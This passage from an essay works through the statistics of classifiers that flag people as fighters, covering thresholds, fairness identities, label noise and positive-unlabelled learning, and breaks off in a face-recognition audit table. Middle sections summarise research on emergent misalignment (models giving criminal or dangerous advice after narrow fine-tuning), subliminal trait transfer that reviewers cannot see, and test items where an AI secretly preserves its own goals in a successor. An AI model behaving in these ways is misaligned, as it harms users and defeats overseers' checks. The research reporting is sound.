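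A classifier can also combine proxies that are weak on their own. If five independent proxies are each three times as common among fighters as among civilians, the odds that a man who shows all five is a fighter are (3/97) × 3⁵, or about 7.5 to one, a probability of 88 per cent. But proxies are seldom independent. Wolf takes from press reports the examples of frequent changes of phone and frequent changes of address, and people who have lost their homes in a war may well do both. If two of the five proxies always occur together, they count as one, and the probability falls to 71 per cent. A program that treats them as separate evidence will overestimate the probability that these displaced people are fighters.

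### What a score means when the population changes

Because fighters are rare, engineers may train a classifier on a collection with equal numbers of fighters and civilians. Its scores are then correct for a population that is half fighters, and somebody has to convert them before using them anywhere else. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for this. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 0.9 is nine to one:

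new odds = old odds × (odds of being a fighter in the new population ÷ odds in the old one)

In the territory, a score of 0.9 from the balanced collection becomes odds of 9 × (3/97), or 0.28 to one, that the man is a fighter. That is a probability of 0.22, so he is probably a civilian.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an army moves a system to a new area. A score of 0.9 that is correct where 3 per cent of adults are fighters should be 0.75 where 1 per cent are. Elkan's formula assumes that fighters and civilians each look the same in the new place as they did in the old one. If herders in the next province carry rifles and those in this one do not, the correction will not be enough.

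### Where the threshold comes from

Once a score is a correct probability, somebody must still decide how high it has to be before an attack. Let C₁ be the cost of attacking a civilian and C₂ the cost of missing a fighter, and let *p* be the probability that a given man is a fighter. Attacking him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C₁, because it is a mistake only if he is a civilian. Leaving him alone has an expected cost of *p* × C₂. Attacking is the less costly choice only when

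*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

Ratios of C₁ to C₂ of 1, 9 and 99 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Elkan derives a general version of this rule and notes that the costs need not be monetary. Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life, but someone does have to decide how many escaped fighters would be as bad as one dead civilian.

If an army attacked everybody on the list of 46,400, it would kill 27,000 fighters and 19,400 civilians. Counting only these outcomes, that would be better than attacking nobody only if a civilian's death is less than 1.4 times as bad as a fighter's escape. An army that used the list only to decide whom to investigate would not be committed to that ratio, because a wrong flag would take up an analyst's time and perhaps violate the civilian's privacy.

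The ratio cannot be derived from data alone. Two armies could have identical records and identical, perfectly calibrated scores, and still draw up different lists because one gave more weight to civilian deaths. An engineer could estimate the ratio from past strikes by finding the probability at which commanders usually went ahead, but this would give the ratio they acted on, which may not be the one they should have used. Part of the "garbage in, garbage out" objection is therefore correct, because the system's decisions depend on a value put into it, and better data cannot correct a bad value.

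### Is the presumption of civilian status a cost ratio?

Article 50 of Protocol I does not fix the ratio, since it does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect a person. According to Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the diplomats who drafted the Protocol discussed the provision without settling the question.

States have since read the presumption in different ways. According to the legal scholar Adil Haque's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, in Just Security, the Netherlands and Spain rule out an attack if there is any doubt, while Britain and France rule one out only if the doubt is substantial, and hold that even substantial doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) quotes another state that would weigh the doubt "against the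 consequences of not attacking". The United States used to deny that the presumption existed. It adopted one in 2023, but the new text disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

Weighing doubt against consequences is very close to applying the threshold rule. Melzer's standard of reasonable certainty is similar, since it varies with the harm that a mistake would do in each case. Schmitt and Schauss summarise an example of Haque's in which a reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader, while near-certainty might be required for a member who does minor administrative work. A reading on which any doubt protects the person fits the rule badly. Taken literally, it requires a probability of exactly 1, which means treating a mistaken attack as infinitely worse than a mistaken decision not to attack, and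 a classifier of this kind could almost never justify an attack.

The presumption also differs from a cost ratio in ways that no choice of ratio can remove. Suppose soldiers suspect a man of being a bomber, and a commander thinks that letting a real bomber through would be ten times as bad as killing an innocent man. The threshold is then 1/11, so the rule favours shooting someone who is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian. Elkan illustrates this logic with a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate. That seems sensible for a bank, but Haque would not allow the same reasoning in war. He holds that an attacker must at least reasonably believe, based on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, that the target is military, and that the balance of costs can only raise the standard above that minimum. A program could use whichever is higher, the minimum or the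 threshold derived from the costs, but the minimum would be a separate moral or legal decision that is not derived from them.

The threshold rule also allows only two choices, attacking or leaving the man alone, so it omits the duty to verify under Article 57. Suppose a man has a 0.95 probability of being a fighter, and attacking a civilian counts as nine times as bad as missing a fighter. If one missed fighter is one unit of loss, attacking now has an expected loss of 0.45, and letting him go has an expected loss of 0.95. If another hour of surveillance would establish whether he is a fighter, and the delay adds a loss of only 0.1, the army should wait, even though he is above the threshold of 0.9. A designer can add waiting to the calculation, but only with an estimate of what the extra hour would reveal.

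Even a large amount of evidence can also be worthless. Haque discusses a coalition air strike in Mosul in 2015 that killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had filmed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition's report treated as consistent with a building used by Islamic State, though it was equally consistent with a family home. An observation that is as likely for civilians as for fighters multiplies the odds by one, so hours of such film should not change the probability. A properly trained classifier would get this right, and could improve on analysts who find what they expect.

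A high base rate can cause the opposite problem. In a valley where 95 per cent of the adult men are fighters, each man has a 0.95 probability of being a fighter before anyone has observed him, so a threshold of 0.9 would make all of them targets. A presumption that protects each person seems to require some evidence about that person, but the threshold rule does not, because the calculation is the same whether the probability comes from watching a man or from counting his neighbours.

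Schmitt and Schauss reject a single fixed threshold. They write out formulas for the factors in a targeting decision, but warn against treating them as mechanical calculations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to states accepting probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. The objection is sound where a score replaces the search for further evidence. It is a weaker argument against using any numbers, because a commander who attacks on his own judgement also accepts some chance of being wrong, and writing that chance down at least lets others dispute it.

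### Two groups and two kinds of fairness

A classifier may also make more mistakes about one population than another. Suppose the imaginary territory is the north of a country. The south also has 1,000,000 adults, mostly from a different ethnic group, but only 1 per cent of them are fighters. One might want a flag to be equally reliable in both regions, civilians in both to run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, and the classifier to miss the same share of fighters in each. In general, no classifier can meet all three conditions.

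Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that shows why:

false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate and the miss rate determine the number of correct flags, and the precision determines how many wrong flags go with them. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of civilians gives the false positive rate. With a precision of 90 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the false positive rate must be 0.31 per cent in the north and 0.10 per cent in the south. A northern civilian is therefore about three times as likely as a southern one to be listed by mistake.

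Chouldechova lists the ways out, and each has a price. The table works them out for the two regions.

| What the designers equalise | False positive rate, north / south | Fighters missed, north / south | Precision, north / south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 0.31% / 0.10% | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 0.10% / 0.10% | 71% / 10% | 90% / 90% |
| False positive rate and miss rate | 0.31% / 0.31% | 10% / 10% | 90% / 75% |

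Protecting civilians equally therefore means either missing most of the fighters in the north or accepting that a quarter of the flags in the south are wrong. The designers could also narrow the gap in absolute terms by finding better evidence, which would lower every error rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anybody sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

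1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each region with a score of 0.6, 60 per cent really are fighters, and likewise for every other score.
2. Balance for the negative class: civilians have the same average score in both regions.
3. Balance for the positive class: fighters have the same average score in both regions.

All of them can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *b* be the base rate in a region, *x* the average score of its civilians and *y* the average score of its fighters. Calibrated scores add up to the number of fighters, so (1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, which rearranges to

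(1 − *b*)*x* = *b*(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both regions, then *x* must equal 3/97 of (1 − *y*) in the north and 1/99 of (1 − *y*) in the south. Both can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so that every civilian scores 0 and every fighter scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate fairness does not help much, because all three conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

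The theorem applies equally to human analysts who assign probabilities, so replacing the software with officers would not avoid it. Deleting ethnicity from the data would not avoid it either, because the theorem's scoring rule already has no access to group membership.

These results settle only a narrow question. Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics called it biased because its false positive rates differed by race. Its defenders called it fair because its precision did not differ by race. The identity shows that both sides could be right about the figures, and that unequal false positive rates alone do not prove prejudice in the designers. But Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the identity doesn't show that the program was fair or which kind of equality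 matters most.

The identity also takes the base rates as given, and in war they are hard to know. Chouldechova warns that crime data include only the offenders the police identified. Suppose that 3 per cent of adults are fighters in both regions, but the army has watched the north more closely and identified three times as many fighters there. The base rates will appear to differ in the army's records, but they are actually equal, so the identity would not require northern civilians to bear a higher risk.

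Equality between groups is different from the principle of distinction. A classifier that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of civilians in both regions would treat the two groups equally while still putting all of those civilians at risk.

### Learning from confirmed fighters and everybody else

The example so far has assumed that the labels are correct. More often, an army will have a short list of confirmed fighters and a large number of people about whom it knows nothing definite. Statisticians call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak say that Lavender used this method to produce its scores and that its operators could set the threshold.

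The crude approach is to train an ordinary classifier as though everyone not on the list were a civilian. If the army has confirmed 6,000 of the territory's 30,000 fighters, the training data will label the other 24,000 as civilians. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that, despite these errors, a simple division corrects the classifier's scores under one assumption.

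The raw score *g* is the probability that a person with certain features is on the confirmed list. Let *f* be the probability that such a person is a fighter, and *c* the share of all fighters whom the army has confirmed. Elkan and Noto assume that the confirmed cases are a completely random selection of the fighters, so that *c* is the same whatever a fighter's features are. To be on the list a person must be a fighter and the army must have confirmed him, so *g* = *f* × *c*, and therefore

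*f* = *g* ÷ *c*.

A raw score of 0.1 means a 0.5 probability that someone is a fighter if the army has confirmed a fifth of the fighters, and a probability of 1 if it has confirmed a tenth. No correct raw score can be higher than *c*, the share of fighters the army has confirmed. Dividing the raw scores by *c* to get probabilities does not change the order in which the classifier ranks people, so an army that did not know *c* could still pick out the 1,000 highest scores, but it could not tell how many of those people were civilians.

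This is an exception to "garbage in, garbage out". Thousands of the labels were wrong, but the corrected scores are still right because the engineers knew how the labels were wrong.

The next difficulty is estimating *c*. Elkan and Noto recommend setting aside some confirmed cases and averaging their raw scores. In a test on artificial data with a true *c* of 0.2, they obtained 0.193 from only 20 such cases. But their derivation assumes that each confirmed case's features alone make it certain to be positive, so no civilian could look like a confirmed fighter. If confirmed fighters have an average probability of being positive of only 0.7 on their features, because hunters and wedding guests share those features, the estimate of *c* will be 30 per cent too low. Every probability will then be too high, and a man whose true probability is 0.63 will be given 0.9.

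Elkan and Noto distinguish a single sample of the population, in which some members have labels, from two samples collected separately, one of confirmed cases and one of the general population. They note from earlier work that separate samples are not enough to identify the base rate. An army with only separate samples needs an estimate of the enemy's numbers from another source, and its probabilities will be only as accurate as that estimate.

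### When the confirmed cases are untypical

Intelligence services find the fighters who use telephones carelessly or whose relatives inform on them, and these fighters may differ a good deal from those who stay hidden.

Suppose that half of the 30,000 fighters have a distinctive pattern of phone use, and the other half avoid phones and look like ordinary civilians in the data. Another 15,000 people have the same pattern for innocent reasons, perhaps because they are traders or couriers. All 6,000 confirmed fighters have the pattern. The classifier finds 30,000 people with the pattern, of whom 6,000 are confirmed fighters, and gives each person a raw score of 0.2. The army knows that it has confirmed a fifth of all fighters, so it divides the score by 0.2 and gets a probability of 1 that each person is a fighter.

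The true probability is 0.5. The army would class 15,000 traders and couriers as certain fighters, and would give the 15,000 fighters who avoid phones a score of zero. Its total would look perfect, because it expected 30,000 fighters and found 30,000. A test on confirmed fighters whose data the engineers had left out of the training set would also look perfect, since all of them would have the pattern.

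Engineers cannot easily detect this from their own data. Claesen and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data*, explain that most standard measures of performance cannot be calculated when nobody knows which cases are negative. Their method for estimating these measures assumes that the known positives are a random sample, which is the assumption in doubt. Elkan and Noto could check their own method on protein records because researchers had already gone through the unlabelled records by hand and found 348 hidden positives. An army would similarly have to investigate a random sample of the unlabelled population thoroughly enough to know who was a fighter.

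Researchers have tried to relax the assumption. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for untypical positives either need an estimate of how likely each case was to receive a label, or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labelling works. The paper proposes a more general assumption, but the confirmed list alone cannot show whether it is true of a particular war. Accuracy also depends on the algorithm, and ranged from about 50 to about 90 per cent in one set of tests in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025).

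### What the numbers take for granted

This arithmetic does not measure the accuracy of any real targeting system. The 2 per cent figure is hypothetical, and a better classifier might wrongly flag one civilian in 100,000. The identities show only which combinations of figures are possible and what else must be true if a claimed figure is correct.

These figures also depend on a fixed definition of "fighter", but the legal meaning depends on time. Suppose only 10,000 of the 30,000 have a continuous combat function, and the other 20,000 take part in the fighting one day in ten. On any given day, about 12,000 people are lawful targets. The classifier still flags 46,400 people, and if it catches 90 per cent of each kind of fighter, 10,800 of those flags are correct that day. Precision drops from 58 to 23 per cent without any change in the software, because most of the people it correctly identified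 as occasional fighters are protected civilians that day.

The arithmetic gives some idea of how much testing a claim of safety needs. Suppose engineers run a classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen people known to be civilians, and it flags none of them. At 95 per cent confidence, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean some 2,900 wrong flags among 970,000 civilians.

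## Experiments on whether a model can be better or worse than its data

Elkan and Noto could correct thousands of wrong labels with one division because they knew how the labels were wrong. Engineers seldom know this, and programmers have long had a pessimistic rule for such cases, "garbage in, garbage out." The phrase appeared in a 1957 newspaper article about US Army mathematicians and their computers, and people usually credit it to George Fuechsel, an early IBM programmer. Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer, recalled in 1864 that people had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures, and that he could not understand the confusion behind the question.

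Applied to a trained model, the argument runs:

1. Data and design determine what a model does.
2. Both come from people, whose knowledge and values are flawed.
3. So the model's judgement cannot be better than theirs.

The premises are true, apart from some randomness in training. The conclusion follows only if flaws pass from the people to the model undiminished. That was a reasonable assumption for Babbage's machine, where one wrong figure spoils a sum. But a trained model bases each answer on thousands or millions of examples, and researchers have found that the errors in them can cancel out, persist or grow.

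### Labels that are wrong at random

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled pictures to the correctly labelled ones in three standard image collections. In a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures for each correctly labelled one. At the maximum, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, most of them by chance, but a network trained on this mixture still read 91 per cent of new digits correctly. Another network, trained on small photographs in ten categories with ten randomly labelled pictures for each correctly labelled one, classified 85 per cent of new photographs correctly.

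Counting the labels explains the result. Suppose the collection has 1,000 correctly labeled pictures of sevens and 100,000 more pictures of sevens with random labels. Each digit gets about 10,000 of the random labels, so "seven" has about 11,000 and every other digit has about 10,000. Most of the labels are wrong, but "seven" is still the most common, and the difference is detectable if the collection is large enough.

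This explanation also shows when the method should fail. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. More noise also required more clean examples. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy took 2,000 clean examples when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. In all these tests, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the individual picture, so a smudged seven was no more likely to have a wrong label than a clear one.

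*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved, for an idealised case with two categories and enough data, that certain networks approach the best accuracy the features allow, provided that random flips affect fewer than half the labels. In the imaginary territory with 30,000 fighters and 970,000 civilians, randomly flipping a fifth of all labels would label 194,000 civilians as fighters and leave only 24,000 fighters correctly labelled. About 89 per cent of the "fighter" labels would be wrong, but a classifier could still learn to separate the two groups as well as the features permit.

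Its scores would still need correcting. Someone who is certainly a fighter would score 0.8 and someone who is certainly a civilian 0.2, because those are the shares of such people labelled "fighter". A threshold of 0.9 would therefore flag nobody. If *q* is the share of labels flipped and *g* is the raw score, the true probability is (*g* − *q*) ÷ (1 − 2*q*), so the engineers again need to know how the labels went wrong.

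### Independent mistakes and shared mistakes

Labels from several fallible people work in a similar way. Suppose several analysts each classify a case correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. With three analysts whose mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The table extends the calculation and compares it with two other possibilities.

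| Analysts voting | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if a fifth of cases fool everyone | Majority right if all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, each analyst is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the cases that do not fool everyone, so the individual average stays at 70 per cent. Voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes there, but accuracy never exceeds 80 per cent because the other 20 per cent of cases fool everyone. Voting can also lower accuracy. If five analysts are each right only 40 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

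Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They trained models to predict the next character in transcripts of games from the website Lichess, including only players below a certain rating. The models were not given the rules, a view of the board or any indication of which moves were good. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several of its lower levels.

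The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest continuation. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move about as often as the human players did. Zhang and colleagues proved that such imitation can never beat the best player in the data, because it is an average of all of them. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the most common move, as in a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders are outvoted. The gain came mostly from a few critical positions in each game.

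A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that this is why. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues add that their method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not. So the chess result refutes the claim that a model can never outperform the people it learns from, but the improvement came from good moves that the players already made often enough.

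### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also improve on its labels by drawing on something it learned elsewhere. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because they expected people to have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, with its usual mistakes.
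2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels.

They then measured how much of the gap the large model had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the comparison model 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half of the gap between them. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. With the smallest supervisor, the share recovered was about 25 per cent, and it rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent on the task closest to learning human values, which was predicting which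 of two chatbot answers people prefer.

The student had already learned a great deal from its general training on text written by people, so it was better than its labels but not better than all its data. A large language model that has read about hunting and weddings might similarly correct some of an analyst's mistakes about armed men, but a classifier trained from scratch on the analyst's labels has no such background knowledge.

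In the same paper, Burns and colleagues ran other tests relevant to "garbage in, garbage out", using sets of labels with identical accuracy but different kinds of mistake. When they flipped labels at random, the student did much better than the labels. When the supervisor's mistakes followed from features that the student could also use, the student copied them and improved very little. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying trivial, and the average share recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student's performance therefore depends on whether it can predict the mistakes in the labels, as well as on how accurate the labels are.

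In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because models trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

Later work has mostly refined this picture. Theorists first attributed the students' success to their greater capacity, restrictions on their training, or stopping the training before they had absorbed the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds that a limited number of labels may prevent the student from reproducing its teacher exactly, even if both have the same capacity. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing among several weak supervisors by their own errors, without considering which errors the student will absorb, can give arbitrarily bad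 results. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction, and confident mistakes do far more damage when conditions differ from those in training.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a task about people's preferences. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, on small models. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Better methods can evidently extract much more from weak labels, but engineers cannot assume that a method will work outside the setting it was developed in. The researchers also needed the correct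 answers to calculate these percentages.

### How training can enlarge a skew

Choosing the most common answer removes blunders in chess, but it can exaggerate a pattern in the data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a program to recognise activities in photographs and identify who was doing them. Women were the cooks in about 67 per cent of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in 84 per cent of the program's predictions for new cooking pictures.

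Programs probably exaggerate imbalances in their data partly because they are trained for accuracy. Suppose that 100 pictures show a kitchen in which the cook is hard to see, and that 67 of the cooks are women. A program that always picks the likelier answer will label all 100 cooks as women and be right 67 times. If it instead labelled 67 of them as women at random, it would match the true proportion but be right only about 56 times.

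Cooking was an unusually strong case. The average increase was 5 percentage points across activities and 3.6 in a separate test with objects. Zhao and colleagues reduced the average exaggeration by 40 to 48 per cent, with little effect on accuracy, by requiring the predictions as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training set.

In targeting, the direction of the exaggeration would depend on the threshold. If 70 per cent of the armed men in unclear footage from one district are fighters, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will flag all of them, including the 30 per cent who are civilians, while one with a threshold of 0.9 will flag none of the men.

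### Training whose effects spread

The programs in these experiments each did one task. General language models raise a further problem, because training them on one narrow task can change how they behave in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

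Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss it.

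Wang and colleagues looked inside the model for the cause and found a pattern of activity that also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They argue that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its general training, and that some of those characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice leads the model to imitate them in other ways too.

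The effect has limits. In mixed datasets, it appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with programming examples it appeared only when three-quarters were insecure. Training a model already damaged by insecure code on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of malicious answers to 0.1 per cent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage as broad but uneven across questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming. Bad medical or financial advice does affect general Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

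The examples can be stories rather than instructions or advice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an assistant trained on very short stories in which a helpful character starts giving harmful advice after someone insults him. The assistant first gave a user careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker.

None of these experiments used targeting data. But an army that fine-tuned a language model on past strike decisions, some of them unlawful, would have reason to test it on many other tasks as well.

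### Traits that pass through harmless data

The examples of bad advice were at least visibly bad, so a careful reader could have removed them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which reading the data would not help. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the design of their experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats.
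2. They have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", although nothing in its training data mentioned animals. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in several OpenAI models and in one smaller open model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as one of several kinds of covert influence, in which human readers and language models checking the data can find at most a slight trace of the trait.

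Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. As its title suggests, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to a network and leaving the rest unchanged. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, although it can cross between models if the teacher's data cover a wide enough range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images as well as text, and reports stronger transfer when the student trains on more of the teacher's output.

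A preference for cats is harmless, and none of these experiments shows one model using numbers to pass on a tendency to see civilians as fighters. But if an army uses one model to label the training data for its successor, checking the labels one by one may not reveal everything the successor learns from them.

### Changing what a model reads

The argument's second premise is that a model's data come from flawed people, but developers can choose which people's text to use and can write more. Several teams have recently altered the large body of text a model first learns from to test how much this changes the model.

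Removing text from the training data works well for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons, which made up roughly 8 to 9 per cent of the data under their stricter filter. The resulting models performed as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data, and resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in a question.

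In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested conduct rather than knowledge. They trained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then gave them thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the bad action, first for subjects that the added documents covered, then for subjects on which the team had written no documents.

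| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, subjects covered | Bad choices, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. After the models were trained further as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unaltered model still made the bad choice on 34 per cent of the questions, and the model with good examples did so on 9 per cent. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the unaltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a tendency may be easier to remove in later training if the early text made it distinct.

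Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of the training documents. The comments judged each passage by a set of written principles. In the larger experiment, models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than ordinary models. In a smaller experiment, the difference was only about 2 points. Comments added near the end of the first stage of training did not help with the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from documents added at that point. The two teams used different texts and tests, so the best timing is still uncertain.

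Later training can also weaken these changes. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a model trained on documents about compassion for animals and trained it further, either to be helpful or to write programs. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the model trained to write programs scored 32 percentage points higher than the one trained to be helpful. Minder and colleagues found that further training on chemistry made all their models more likely to answer harmful requests, and that mixing in a small number of the earlier safety examples reversed most of this effect.

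These effects are large, but they were found in fairly small models making hypothetical choices. The results still show that a model need not adopt the average values of its training data. This makes the developers' own values more important, because someone has to decide which conduct the added text should praise.

### The argument corrected

A version of the argument that fits the experiments would run:

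1. Data and design determine what a model does, and flawed people produce both.
2. Mistakes in the data tend to cancel if they are independent of one another and the right answer is still the most common one for each kind of case. A model can also correct some mistakes with knowledge from the rest of its training.
3. Mistakes that the labellers share, and that a model can predict from its inputs, tend to pass into the model. Training can enlarge them or spread them to other tasks.
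4. So a model can be better than the people who taught it, but nobody should expect it to correct their shared mistakes unless someone supplies independent evidence of the truth.

Labels of "combatant" probably contain mistakes, since an analyst may attach the wrong file to a clip or misjudge a case at the end of a long shift. With enough examples, a classifier can learn despite these mistakes. But such mistakes still matter once the system is in use, because if one man's record contains a wrong phone number, errors in other people's records don't cancel it out.

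Analysts are likely to share the more serious mistakes, because those in one army learn the same indicators, read the same intelligence files and watch the same kind of film, often without knowing local customs. Their mistakes depend on what a person looks like, so the classifier can predict them. Labelling the wrong thing, such as family membership instead of conduct, also produces predictable errors. Suppose the training data include 1,000 herders who carry rifles to protect their animals, and analysts have labelled 600 of them as fighters. A classifier that cannot tell the herders apart will learn to give each one a score of about 0.6, and 100,000 more examples from the same analysts would only make that figure more precise.

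Labellers with different backgrounds could help, because people who know the district would recognise most of the herders and make different mistakes from the analysts. The improvement would be hard to measure, though. Zhang and colleagues could measure their chess models' improvement because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. After a strike, the army may have nothing to compare the label with except the intelligence it was based on.

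## Measured bias in systems that recognise or score people

A classifier is most likely to pick up analysts' mistakes when they are shared and predictable, as mistakes about particular groups of people often are. Auditors have looked for such mistakes in civilian software by running it on people whose identity, age or health they already know and comparing error rates between groups. None of the audits described here tested whether a system could tell a combatant from a civilian, but they show where unequal errors come from and how much people can do about them.

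### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as men or women. In two photo collections already used for such tests, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified.

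| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
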